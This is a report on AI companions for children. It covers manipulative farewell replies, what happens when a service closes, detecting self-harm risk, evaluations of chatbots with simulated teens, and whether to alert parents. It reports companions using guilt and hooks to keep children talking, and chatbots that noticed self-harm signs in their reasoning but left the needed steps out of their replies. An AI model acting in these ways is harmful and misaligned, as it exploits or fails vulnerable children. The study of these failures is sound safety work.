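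A better target might be what children say the next day, such as whether the chat helped and whether they had wanted to stop sooner. The hint in the farewell experiments made chats longer but not more appealing, so a company could reject any change that does the same. This check would miss a dependent child who enjoys the chats. To find that child, the company would have to ask about sleep, school and friends, which would mean collecting more private information.

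Whatever a company rewards, it can test before release whether its companion discourages children from ending a conversation. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues would make a simple, similar test. A company or regulator could write a conversation in a child's words, end it with a goodbye and count the replies that make leaving harder. They should repeat the test with simulated children who seem lonely or upset, because a model may treat them differently.

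### Clean goodbyes and no claimed feelings

A clean goodbye is short and has no questions or new subjects. This remedy has the clearest measured result, because the neutral farewell in the first experiment was very close to a clean goodbye. After "Goodbye and take care" and a wish for a peaceful day, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. The participants were adults, but there is little reason to wait for a trial with children before removing a trick that doesn't benefit them.

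Software can recognise many goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings, and found it accurate when they checked a sample by hand. Namvarpour and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a layer of software around the model that would check each draft reply to a goodbye for guilt, hints or claims of suffering before the child sees it.

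However, most people leave without saying goodbye. Only 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections contained a farewell, although the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. So a company also has to limit notifications meant to bring the child back, and let the model end some replies without a question.

A goodbye can also be a distress signal. If a teen has just written about suicide and then says goodbye, the companion should urge the teen to contact someone who can help, rather than reply with a cheerful "sleep well."

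A rule against companions claiming to have feelings removes one source of the guilt that teens described on Reddit. It would not cover the most effective reply in the experiments, "I want to say one more thing," because that reply doesn't claim a feeling. A company needs both rules and should also apply them to characters that users write. Otherwise, anyone can bring back the pleading by writing a character as a jealous boyfriend.

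### Memory, time limits and reminders

Memory makes a companion more useful and harder to give up. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt that her companion cared because it brought up a small detail from days earlier. OpenAI has found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general increase. A companion could remember that a boy has a maths test on Friday without storing a history of their "friendship", and it could let him see and delete what it keeps. Setting these limits from the start is better than adding them later, since an attached child may feel rejected if the companion suddenly forgets things.

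A time limit can protect sleep, but shorter sessions won't make a manipulative reply harmless, because the hint worked equally well after five minutes. Cutting a child off in the middle of a disclosure would be dangerous, so the software should let the child finish and show where to get help.

Break reminders are gentler and easier to ignore. In a 2016 study of families with children aged one to five, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues found that children tended to be more upset about ending screen time when parents gave a two-minute warning, and less upset when it ended at a natural stopping point. Parents may have given warnings when they already expected trouble, and a toddler's reaction to turning off cartoons is a poor guide to how a teen will react to leaving a companion. Still, it may be easier to stop when a story or a practice conversation has finished than when a reminder interrupts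 it.

Besides its break reminders, OpenAI has written rules for how its models should treat teens. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it commits to putting teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, treating teens neither as small children nor as adults, and setting clear expectations. CDO Magazine reports that under these rules, models should avoid immersive romantic role-play with teens.

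These rules state how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the announcement gives no results. They also depend on OpenAI recognising a teen, though it says it will use the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age. Some evidence suggests that safeguards can change how a system responds. With SAFE-Teen, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. This doesn't show whether children become less dependent, which a company could study by following them for several months.

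### When a companion disappears

Restricting or changing a companion can harm children who are already attached to it. Namvarpour and colleagues found a post by someone who had a panic attack on waking to find a site unavailable, and another by someone who felt that a character had died after an update changed its personality. A minor who had used an app to cope with mental health problems lost access because of an age restriction. Teens who were not upset by such changes had less reason to post, so these accounts show that the distress can be severe but not how often it occurs.

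Companions disappear for many reasons, including the closure of the company that runs them. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its roughly $800 robot for children aged five to ten, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents posted videos of children crying. Embodied wrote a letter to help families explain the loss, and later released software that let owners with some technical skill keep the robot running.

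Character.AI withdrew more gradually when it closed open-ended chat to minors. It announced the change on 29 October 2025, limited minors to two hours of chat a day, lowered the limit over the following weeks and ended access by 25 November. Four weeks is much better than one morning, but it may be short for a teen who has confided in the same character every night for a year.

Keeping an unsafe companion running carries risks, even for children who would be distressed to lose it. Some people argue that this distress is a reason not to restrict those children's access, but that would let companies justify a product by the dependence it has helped create. A sudden ban can also do harm by removing a child's only outlet on a bad night or sending them to a less careful app. Namvarpour and colleagues describe users who moved their characters elsewhere, and one who built a replacement because waiting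 for access to return was unbearable. Some posters supported limits on sexual material for younger users but wanted to keep the comfort and creative play.

A company that is closing a companion service should tell the child the end date, repeat it and reduce use in steps, unless the product poses an immediate danger. It can let the child save favourite stories or conversations, though a full copy of the character might prolong the attachment. Before the last day, it should offer the child a way to reach a person, particularly if the child has talked about self-harm. A message from the companion such as "I'll miss you forever" would make the child feel responsible for a loss that the company chose. The company should instead explain that it is closing the service and that the child did nothing wrong.

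A company that runs out of money may not have the staff or servers to do any of this. Regulators could require companies that sell companions to children to prepare a closing plan and set aside enough money to carry it out. Parents can help by treating the loss as real. Telling a nine-year-old who is crying over a robot that it was only a machine does little to help, since he may already have known that.

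## Detecting self-harm risk in a conversation

A companion that lets a teen leave without pressure still has to detect when "goodbye" signals a risk of self-harm. Companies usually look for this risk in stages. Software scores each message, checks it against the child's earlier messages, and estimates how serious the danger is. The companion may then ask the child a question. In some products, a trained person reads the conversation before the company contacts anyone.

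### Scoring each message

The first stage is a classifier like the ones that score emotions, but with labels such as "suicidal thoughts" or "recent self-injury". If a message's score passes a cut-off, the software flags it. The software can then show a crisis line, pass the conversation to a more careful model or queue it for a reviewer. The flag has no effect if the company hasn't decided what should follow. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages but never ended a conversation.

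"This homework is killing me" contains an alarming word but is probably just a complaint. A boy who writes that he gave his brother his games console because "he'll need it more than me" uses no alarming words, though giving away treasured things can be a warning sign. A lower threshold for flagging messages would catch more like his, but also many from boys who are just being generous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags).

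OpenAI also estimated that in October 2025, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. If the 0.15% rate still held, about 1.35 million people would have such conversations each week.

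These figures cover users of all ages, and OpenAI did not publish separate ones for teens. They also depend on the company's own detection methods, which it was still improving, and it warned that the estimates could change substantially. They leave out teens who are planning suicide but write nothing to the chatbot that suggests it.

### Remembering what the child said before

Software may miss signs of self-harm risk if it can't access a child's earlier chats. For example, a girl might write on Tuesday that everyone would be fine without her, then ask in a new chat on Friday how to write a letter that her parents will keep. The second message looks harmless without the first.

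*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models and eight clinicians could identify suicidal statements at different points in a conversation. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, into psychotherapy transcripts and artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false positives, the clinicians averaged 0.86 whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns. Models from every family got worse as the conversation grew longer, but the strongest started with high scores, and eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns.

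Accuracy depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length, and models did worst when the earlier turns were adversarial. Repeating the model's instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy in the therapy transcripts, which is a simple fix for a companion that talks to the same teen for hours. The task was to judge individual statements, so it did not test whether a model can connect several messages that each look harmless.

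OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about signs of danger in earlier chats. A specially trained model writes the notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases where the signs were spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39%. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so we can't tell how many unsafe responses remained.

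The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them probably contain mistakes. A mistaken note that a girl "has a plan" could affect how the companion treats her for weeks. As with guesses about mood, saving her own words with the date would be safer.

Some deterioration may not appear in the text. *It Is the Journey Not the Destination*, a viewpoint, argues that a user can get worse through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people without the chatbot ever writing anything overtly unsafe. A system could look for these patterns in how a child uses it, but it would have to monitor the child more closely.

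### Severity and two clinical tools

Flagged messages differ greatly in urgency, so the system needs to sort them into levels. Clinicians already have tools for sorting young people by urgency, and two are especially useful here.

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) come from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). According to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, they consist of four yes-or-no questions. A "yes" to any of them is a positive result and leads to a fifth question, about whether the patient is having suicidal thoughts right now. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale puts more emphasis on degrees of severity. *Instruments to assess suicide risk* lists its five levels of suicidal thinking and its separate sections on how intense the thoughts are, what the person has done, and how much physical harm any attempt caused. The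 table shows roughly how the two tools correspond.

| What the child discloses | Columbia scale | ASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes to be dead | Level 1 | Question 1 (past few weeks) |
| Feels that they or their family would be better off if they were dead | No separate level | Question 2 (past few weeks) |
| Thinks about suicide, without details | Level 2 | Question 3 (past week) |
| Has thought about how | Level 3 | No separate question |
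| Has some intention of acting | Level 4 | No separate question |
| Has a plan and intends to act | Level 5 | No separate question |
| Has attempted suicide before | Behaviour section | Question 4 (ever) |
| Has self-injured without wanting to die | Behaviour section | No separate question |

The ASQ's fifth question doesn't fit in a single row because a child at any of the middle levels might answer "yes" to it.

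A chatbot can use the distinctions in this table and the tools' plain wording. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* recommends direct language and says that people need no mental health training to ask the questions. It advises each organisation to decide beforehand what should happen after each pattern of answers. A company that makes AI companions should do the same before launch.

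The company can't assume that the tools' published accuracy applies to its software. When researchers developed the ASQ, it identified 96.9% of the young patients whom a longer questionnaire classed as having serious suicidal thoughts, and it correctly cleared 87.6% of the others. Those patients had been asked the questions directly, so software that guesses the answers from a chat about school would need its own validation with children. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* notes that nobody had validated the ASQ itself among American Indian and Alaska Native patients, although clinics use it with them.

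Silence is also harder to interpret in a companion chat than in a hospital. Hospital staff count a patient's refusal to answer an ASQ question as a positive result and follow it up, but a teen who doesn't answer a companion may have left to eat dinner. The questions also need to suit the child's age. The Columbia Lighthouse Project offers a separate screener for children aged 6 to 11 and other versions for those aged four and five. Asking a five-year-old the teenage questions through a talking toy would produce very little useful information.

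These screening questions are meant to start an assessment by a person. NIMH's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment* guides clinicians after a positive ASQ. They see the young person alone if possible, and ask about plans, past attempts, sleep, bullying and reasons for living. They then interview the parent and child together, help them make a safety plan and choose one of four outcomes, ranging from no further action to an emergency psychiatric evaluation. Someone must physically stay with a patient who is having suicidal thoughts at that moment, which a chatbot can't do, although it can ask some of the same questions.

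### Why a severity level is not a forecast

Clinicians are poor at predicting suicide attempts, even with far more information, so "level 4" shouldn't be read as a prediction that a child will attempt suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* describes a meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin and colleagues of 365 studies that followed people over time. Any single risk factor, such as a diagnosis or earlier suicidal thoughts, predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. The review adds that no therapist would rely on one or two factors alone, so this result doesn't show how well a full clinical judgement predicts suicide attempts or deaths.

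Statistical models that combine risk factors still predict suicide poorly. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* cites a review of models that predict death by suicide. For most of them, at most 1% of the people classed as high-risk later died by suicide. Suicide is rare, and people often move from thinking about it to acting within hours or days, so a warning based on someone's history gives little indication of when they might act.

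Even suicidal thoughts are a weaker sign of suicide risk than most people would expect. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* describes two meta-analyses in which psychiatric patients who had suicidal thoughts had less than three times the odds of suicide of those who didn't. A company therefore can't assume that a child who never mentions suicide is safe.

Screening works better when teens are asked directly and the prediction covers only a few months. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*, Brent, Horowitz and colleagues (2023) followed 2,740 patients aged 12 to 17 from American emergency departments for three months. Of the 163 who attempted suicide in that time, 155 had screened positive on the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ). But 44% of all the patients screened positive, and only 12.7% of those attempted suicide,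 compared with 0.5% of those who screened negative.

Teens with a positive result were about 24 times as likely to attempt suicide as those with a negative result, but seven out of eight of them made no attempt. Many of those who made no attempt probably needed help anyway. The study deliberately included many patients who had come for psychiatric reasons, so its attempt rates don't apply to ordinary chatbot users. A severity level is more useful for deciding what help a child needs right away than for predicting what they will do, and a company shouldn't present it to a parent as a probability of suicide.

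### Asking the child

When a message is ambiguous, the companion can ask the child about self-harm. In a 2005 trial by Madelyn Gould and colleagues with more than 2,300 American high school students, those who answered survey questions about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal two days later than those who did not. This was also true of students with depression or a past suicide attempt. The students answered a researcher's survey rather than a companion's question, but the trial is still good evidence against avoiding the subject out of the common fear that asking will put the idea into a child's head.

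A useful question is short and specific. If a girl writes that everyone would be fine without her, the companion might say, "That sounds painful. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If she says yes, it can ask whether she is thinking about it now and whether someone is with her. If she is alone and in danger, the companion should connect her with a person rather than work through a clinical interview, because more questions would delay that help.

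The wording of a question affects whether teens report a suicide attempt. In the study by Brent and colleagues, 705 teens answered "yes" to the ASQ question about whether they had ever tried to kill themselves. The total rose to 793 when the researchers also counted teens who reported an attempt in response to other wording, such as having hurt themselves while at least partly wanting to die. A companion that asks once and accepts "no" would miss some of these teens.

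Brent and colleagues also tested a computerised screen that chooses each question from a pool of 72 based on the previous answers. It used about 11 questions per teen and was better overall than the ASQ at ranking who was most at risk. But at the cut-off the researchers considered best, only 14.4% of its positive results preceded an attempt, so a person still needs to look into the answers.

### Human reviewers

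A human reviewer can recognise when the classifier has taken song lyrics, a school essay on *Romeo and Juliet* or a joke between friends literally. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes human review for adults who have named someone to be told if they are in danger. Software detects a possible serious concern, and a small, specially trained team reads the case before the company notifies anyone. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

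Even a review within an hour, which is quick for a company, can be slow in a crisis, so the companion has to urge the child to get immediate help without waiting for the reviewer. Reviewers also see only text. They can't hear the child's voice or call the school, and they will sometimes disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular ChatGPT replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging replies, not danger, but there is little reason to expect much closer agreement when reviewers judge an unhappy 14-year-old's risk from a few lines of text.

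### One million teens

The base rate is the share of all users who are at risk in a given period. When it is very low, even an accurate system mostly flags people who are safe. If one million teens use a companion in a week and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% applies to them, 1,500 are at risk and 998,500 are not.

Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of the teens in danger (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the false ones. These four rates are illustrative because no company has published such figures for teens.

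| | In danger | Not in danger | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teens | 1,500 | 998,500 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Kept by reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The classifier misses 150 teens in danger, and the reviewers wrongly dismiss another 135, so the system misses 285 in all, or almost one in five. Review greatly reduces false alarms, but reviewers can't catch teens the classifier never flagged.

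Reviewers would also have to read 11,335 conversations each week. At five minutes each, that is about 945 hours, or full-time work for 24 people, and they would have to cover nights and weekends. A company that can't afford this will be tempted to raise the classifier's cut-off, which would make it miss more children without anyone noticing.

Raising specificity makes flags more reliable than raising sensitivity does. If sensitivity rose from 90% to 99%, the classifier would find 135 more teens, but only 13% of its flags would be right. If specificity rose from 99% to 99.9% instead, false flags would fall to about 1,000 and 57% of flags would be right. A vendor who advertises that its system "catches 99% of at-risk teens" has left out the specificity, which determines how many families would get a false alarm.

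The base rate matters just as much. If 1% of the teens were in danger, 48% of the original classifier's flags would be correct. A service for teens already in treatment might have a rate that high, but a homework app almost certainly wouldn't, so a company can't expect a classifier that worked well in a clinic to be as precise elsewhere.

About 9,985 false flags a week add up to more than half a million a year. They would be spread unevenly, because a teen who writes horror stories or uses dark humour could set off the classifier every week, while most others never would.

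### How sure the system should be before it acts

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a child is in danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the company acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × *M*. It should act when doing nothing has the higher expected cost:

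*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging this gives:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The company should act when the probability of danger exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a missed danger.

Suppose missing a child at risk does 100 units of harm. A gentle question to a child who turns out to be fine might do 1 unit, because she says "no, I just meant I'm tired" and carries on. A needless parent alert could do 25, because it might frighten the parents, start an argument and teach the child not to confide in anyone again.

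| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | 1 | 1 / 101, or about 1% |
| Parent alert | 25 | 25 / 125, or 20% |

In the example of a million teens, 12% of the classifier's flags are correct. That is well above the threshold for asking the child a question but below the threshold for alerting a parent. Once a reviewer confirms a flag, the probability that it is correct rises to 71%, which is above both thresholds. A flagged message can therefore justify asking the child straight away but waiting for a reviewer before telling anyone else.

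These weights are invented too, and people will disagree about them. The formula is still useful because a company using it has to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. It also assumes that acting in time prevents the harm, which overstates what a question can do. If a question prevented only a tenth of the harm, the relevant weight of a miss would be 10 and the threshold would rise to about 9%, still below the 12% for an unreviewed flag. For a parent alert, the larger problem is that the formula ignores the harm even a correct alert can do in some homes.

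The companion shouldn't treat a "no" as proof that a teen is safe either. Suppose it questions all 11,335 flagged teens, and one in five of those in danger denies it. If every teen who is fine also says no, 270 of the 10,255 teens who say no are in danger, or 2.6%. This is more than 17 times the rate among all the teens, flagged or not. The companion can accept the answer, tell the teen where to find help and pay closer attention for a while. Asking again after every sad message would teach teens to avoid the subject.

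### How chatbots perform with simulated teens

Chatbots respond fairly reliably when someone mentions suicide outright. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested them with opening messages based on the Columbia scale, from a wish never to wake up to a stated intention to die that day. If a chatbot didn't suggest outside help, the researchers sent another message of the same severity, up to five in all. Every conversation produced a referral at this stage.

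Teens often say less than that. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when a teen hints, refuses help or argues. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teens aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions. A language model played the teen for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot asked about something the teen had held back, offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teen. For example, the teen might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another.

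The study produced 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another model judged them against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without extra instructions. These told the chatbot that the user was a teen and that it should put safety first, discourage dependence and direct teens in immediate danger to crisis support.

| Failure rate | No extra instructions | Told that the user is a teen |
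|---|---|---|
| All criteria, all chatbots | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Best chatbot | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| Worst chatbot | 62.4% | 43.6% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Self-harm | Near 75% | Near 75% |

The instructions worked well against behaviour they specifically discouraged, such as fostering dependence, but made no difference to the detection of hints. That makes sense, because telling a model to keep teens safe doesn't teach it what a hint looks like. A company that uses age prediction to switch on a teen mode should not expect that mode to fix the detection problem.

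These percentages make the chatbots look worse than they were in individual conversations. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so one bad reply to an argumentative teen counted as a failure even if its replies to the other teens were good. The criteria on indirect suicide risk and recent self-harm also had no "partial" rating. The self-harm criterion required the chatbot to check for both injury and suicidal intent, so one that asked kindly about only the injury would probably have failed.

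Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they generated before each reply, which gives some idea of where detection fails. When the teen's opening message contained a detail that clinicians considered important, these chatbots treated it as a safety concern in their reasoning 69% of the time. In most other cases they mentioned the detail without connecting it to any danger, and they almost never left it out.

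Models often responded inadequately even when they noticed the risk. When a model identified a risk in its reasoning but didn't plan everything the criterion required, 58% of replies failed, compared with 66% when it missed the risk altogether. When it noticed the risk and planned the full response, only 14% failed. In one conversation, Grok 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the teen was still thinking about self-harm, but didn't ask about it in its reply. The usual reason for skipping a step was that the teen had already refused help. These figures are approximate, because saved reasoning may leave out part of what shaped a reply and a model did the labelling. They still suggest that companies should specify how models should respond to each level of danger, as well as training them to recognise it.

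### Checking the judge, and the limits of simulation

Mock and colleagues compared the judging model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with ten clinicians. Three clinicians independently rated each of 30 conversations. When at least two agreed, the model matched their answer 91% of the time. This rate is less impressive than it sounds because most of these decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all, and it usually didn't.

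Only 58 decisions tested the most important question, whether the judge model and the clinicians rated a relevant reply the same way. Agreement on those was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Across all the ratings, the three clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55, so part of the disagreement reflects real differences over what a safe reply is. The researchers also used the 30 conversations to choose the judge and refine the criteria, so the conversations weren't an independent test. Differences of a few points between chatbots therefore mean little, but a gap as wide as 7.5% to 43.6% is hard to attribute to the judge's errors.

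No teen took part in the study or checked whether the simulated messages sounded right. Clinicians rated them as mostly or very realistic, but clinicians meet teens who have already reached a clinic. Twenty exchanges also can't reproduce a year of nightly conversations. The researchers tested the models through developer APIs, so the results don't reflect any separate classifier, review team or parent alert that a company adds to its own app. Because the clinicians wrote scenarios around known dangers, the 52% failure rate doesn't mean chatbots miss half of all hints in ordinary use.

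In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a chatbot can earn the top rating for recognising risk if it responds properly to at least 60% of the risky messages in a conversation and misses none about planning or attempting suicide. Other tests could copy this rule. Without the condition about suicide, a chatbot could ignore the most dangerous message and still earn the top rating by responding well to milder ones.

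None of SAFE-Teen's 22 criteria penalises a chatbot for asking about suicide when nothing is wrong. A chatbot that asked every teen in every conversation could do well on the suicide criteria even if teens found it unbearable to use. The test measures misses and harmful replies, so it doesn't provide the specificity needed for the calculation for a million teens. To estimate specificity, a company would have to run its detector on a large sample of ordinary teenage conversations, including song lyrics and complaints about homework, and have clinicians check what it flagged and a sample of what it didn't.

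## Deciding whether to tell someone without the child's consent

A 15-year-old girl tells an AI companion that she has been thinking about suicide. A reviewer reads the conversation and believes her, but she asks the company not to tell anyone. The company can keep talking to her and offering a crisis line, or it can contact an adult against her wishes. People who agree about how much danger she faces may still disagree about what the company should do.

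### The case for telling

The simplest argument for telling someone is that the girl may die, whereas a parent and daughter can usually recover from a broken confidence. Suicidal crises are often short, so an adult who helps her through one night may do a lot of good. A parent can sit with her, make the house safer or drive her to hospital. The companion can't do any of these things, and her parents won't do them if they don't know she is in danger.

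Parents often don't know that their child confides in a chatbot. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 Reddit posts from teenagers' communities with 139 from parenting communities. Of the teenagers' posts, 27% mentioned emotional support as a benefit of companions, compared with 5% of the parents'. The researchers' explanation is that parents notice hours of late-night use, and sexual messages if they read the chat, but not a teen venting about a fight with a friend. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of families, but the explanation is plausible.

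The girl's age also matters. Adults overrule children partly because children are still learning to weigh the distant future against how they feel now, and despair makes that harder for anyone. A child who is Gillick competent can consent to treatment without a parent's agreement, but can't always refuse it. In 1992 the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes.

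Clinicians who promise teenagers privacy make an exception for serious danger, and most would tell a parent about a suicide plan. Some evidence suggests that involving adults helps. In a trial led by the psychologist Cheryl King, 448 suicidal teens in psychiatric hospitals received usual care, either alone or with support from adults they had chosen and staff had taught how to help. Eleven to 14 years later, 2 people in the group with the added support had died of any cause, compared with 13 in the group with usual care alone. These numbers are small, and an unexpected text message to an unprepared parent is a much weaker intervention than support from trained adults the teen chose.

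### The case against telling

The adult who receives the alert may be the reason the child is suicidal. A father who hits his daughter could learn from the alert that she has been talking about him, and punish her for it. Less extreme homes can be unsafe too. *Seen but not heard*, a set of British interviews with young people referred to mental health services for suicidality, describes children with very complicated family lives that professionals didn't always recognise. Some of their parents became involved even though the children had not chosen it.

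An alert can also reveal more than the child's risk of self-harm. If a girl is in despair because her girlfriend left her, her parents will ask what happened, and she may have to choose between lying and coming out to them that night. Companies should expect this to happen often. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) surveyed 154 American teens who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and only 21% described themselves as heterosexual. The researchers recruited through Instagram, so the figure doesn't hold for suicidal teens in general, but it is too low for companies to ignore.

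False alarms also do harm. If a boy's horror story triggers an alert, he has to calm his frightened parents, and he learns that someone reads what he writes. Even a correct alert may lead a parent to take away the phone, and with it the companion and the child's easiest way to reach a crisis line. In the posts Berkane and colleagues studied, parents mostly described managing companion use by restricting it (39%) or supervising it (37%), and only 3% described using the companion with their child.

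Finally, children who expect the companion to tell someone may not disclose anything. Unlike the other objections, this one concerns children who never appear in the company's records.

### What teens say about parents finding out

Researchers have asked teens about confidentiality for decades, but nearly always about confidentiality with doctors, therapists and relatives. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed 1,295 American high school students. Of these, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

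The survey by Spears and colleagues deals directly with suicide. It didn't require a parent's permission, a requirement that would have kept out many of the teens who were hiding the most. Of the 154 teens, 28% had told no relative, friend or partner about their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Including another 30 teens who had told everyone in their lives lowers that figure to about 23%.

The teens then rated their reasons for not telling the person they otherwise confided in most. On a scale from 0 to 4, wanting to handle it alone averaged 2.6, fear of a bad reaction 2.4, and not wanting anyone to intervene 1.5. Promising never to alert anyone would do little to change a teen's wish to handle it alone, so a company that made this promise shouldn't assume that every silent teen would start talking.

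Many young people don't tell professionals about suicidal thoughts either. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had thought about suicide and had seen a mental health professional. Spears and colleagues report that 39% had never told the professional about these thoughts. They list fear of losing control, going to hospital and parents finding out among the common barriers in this and earlier research.

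In the interviews for *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, teens described holding back on screening questions because they didn't know what doctors had to tell their parents. Several wanted their parents out of the room, and one had friends whose parents had dismissed such disclosures. Uncertainty about the rules seems to discourage disclosure, so an accurate notice might reassure some teens, even if it contains an exception they dislike.

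Other teens do tell someone about their suicidal thoughts or attempts. Among the 100 adolescent inpatients studied in Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, the disclosure rate was 75% for suicidal thoughts and 84% for attempts. Inpatients are an unusual group, because telling someone is one way teens get to hospital.

### Deterrence comes from the rule

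Once the girl has sent her message, alerting her mother can't deter her from sending it. She may confide less in future, which is a real harm, but if an alert would help her tonight, her case taken alone seems to favour sending one. However, the same reasoning applies to every child in her position, so a company that follows it each time has adopted a rule of alerting. The next child will learn the rule from the opening notice or from a friend, and may then decide not to send such a message.

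The company therefore has to consider, when it writes the rule, whether telling someone will deter other children from confiding. A reviewer who reads a child's plan to harm themselves that night should not stay silent to protect other children's trust, because the company already considered that trust when it decided what the rule covers.

A simple calculation shows how much deterrence a rule can bear. Let *s* be the share of disclosing teens whom in-chat support helps on its own, *a* the share helped by support plus alerts, and *d* the share who stop disclosing because of the alerts. Alerts help more teens overall when

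(1 − *d*) × *a* > *s*

which is the same as

*d* < 1 − *s* / *a*

If support alone helps 20% of the teens who disclose and support plus alerts helps 30%, alerts help more teens overall only when *d* is below 1 − 20/30, or one third. The table starts with 1,000 teens who would disclose without alerts.

| Share who stop disclosing | Teens who still disclose | Helped with alerts | Helped without alerts |
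|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 200 |
| One third | 667 | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 500 | 150 | 200 |

The calculation assumes that teens who stop disclosing get no help anywhere else. If 5% of them got help elsewhere, the limit would rise from a third to 40%. It also assumes that alerts harm nobody. If alerts harmed 5% of disclosing teens as much as help benefits the others, the net benefit would fall from 30% to 25% and the limit to 20%. Finally, it assumes that teens who stop disclosing are no different from those who continue. This is probably wrong, since those with the most to fear from their parents have the strongest reason to stop. An alert might not have helped those teens, but they would also lose the in-chat support. A rule that helps 270 teens instead of 200 may therefore leave some children in the worst homes worse off.

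Nobody has measured *s*, *a* or *d* for AI companions. The nearest experiment is a trial by Ford and colleagues that used a recorded appointment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). Promising some form of confidentiality raised the share of students willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 46.5%. Stating the exceptions, rather than promising complete secrecy, reduced the share willing to return by about a seventh. If alerts put off the same proportion of suicidal teens, the alerts would easily pass the test in the example.

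But most of those students presumably weren't suicidal, and the one-in-seven loss concerns coming back rather than confiding. In 2002 Diane Reddy and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Nearly half said they would stop using all the clinics' sexual health services. But that rule would have applied to every girl who asked for contraceptives, while a companion's rule can be limited to children in serious danger, and people don't always do what they say they will. Still, the two results fall on either side of one third, so the existing evidence can't settle the question.

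A company could learn something about *d* by introducing alerts in one region before another and comparing how often teens mention suicidal thoughts. Finding *s* and *a* would be harder, because a company rarely learns what happened after the chat ended. In the meantime, limiting alerts to serious danger seems better than using a broader rule. Teens with passing thoughts would have less to fear from mentioning them, and most of the benefit of alerts probably comes from the dangerous cases.

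### One message or a pattern

Parents and professionals don't agree on how narrow the rule should be. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight American parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Each read extracts from Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21, and said what was risky and who should be told.

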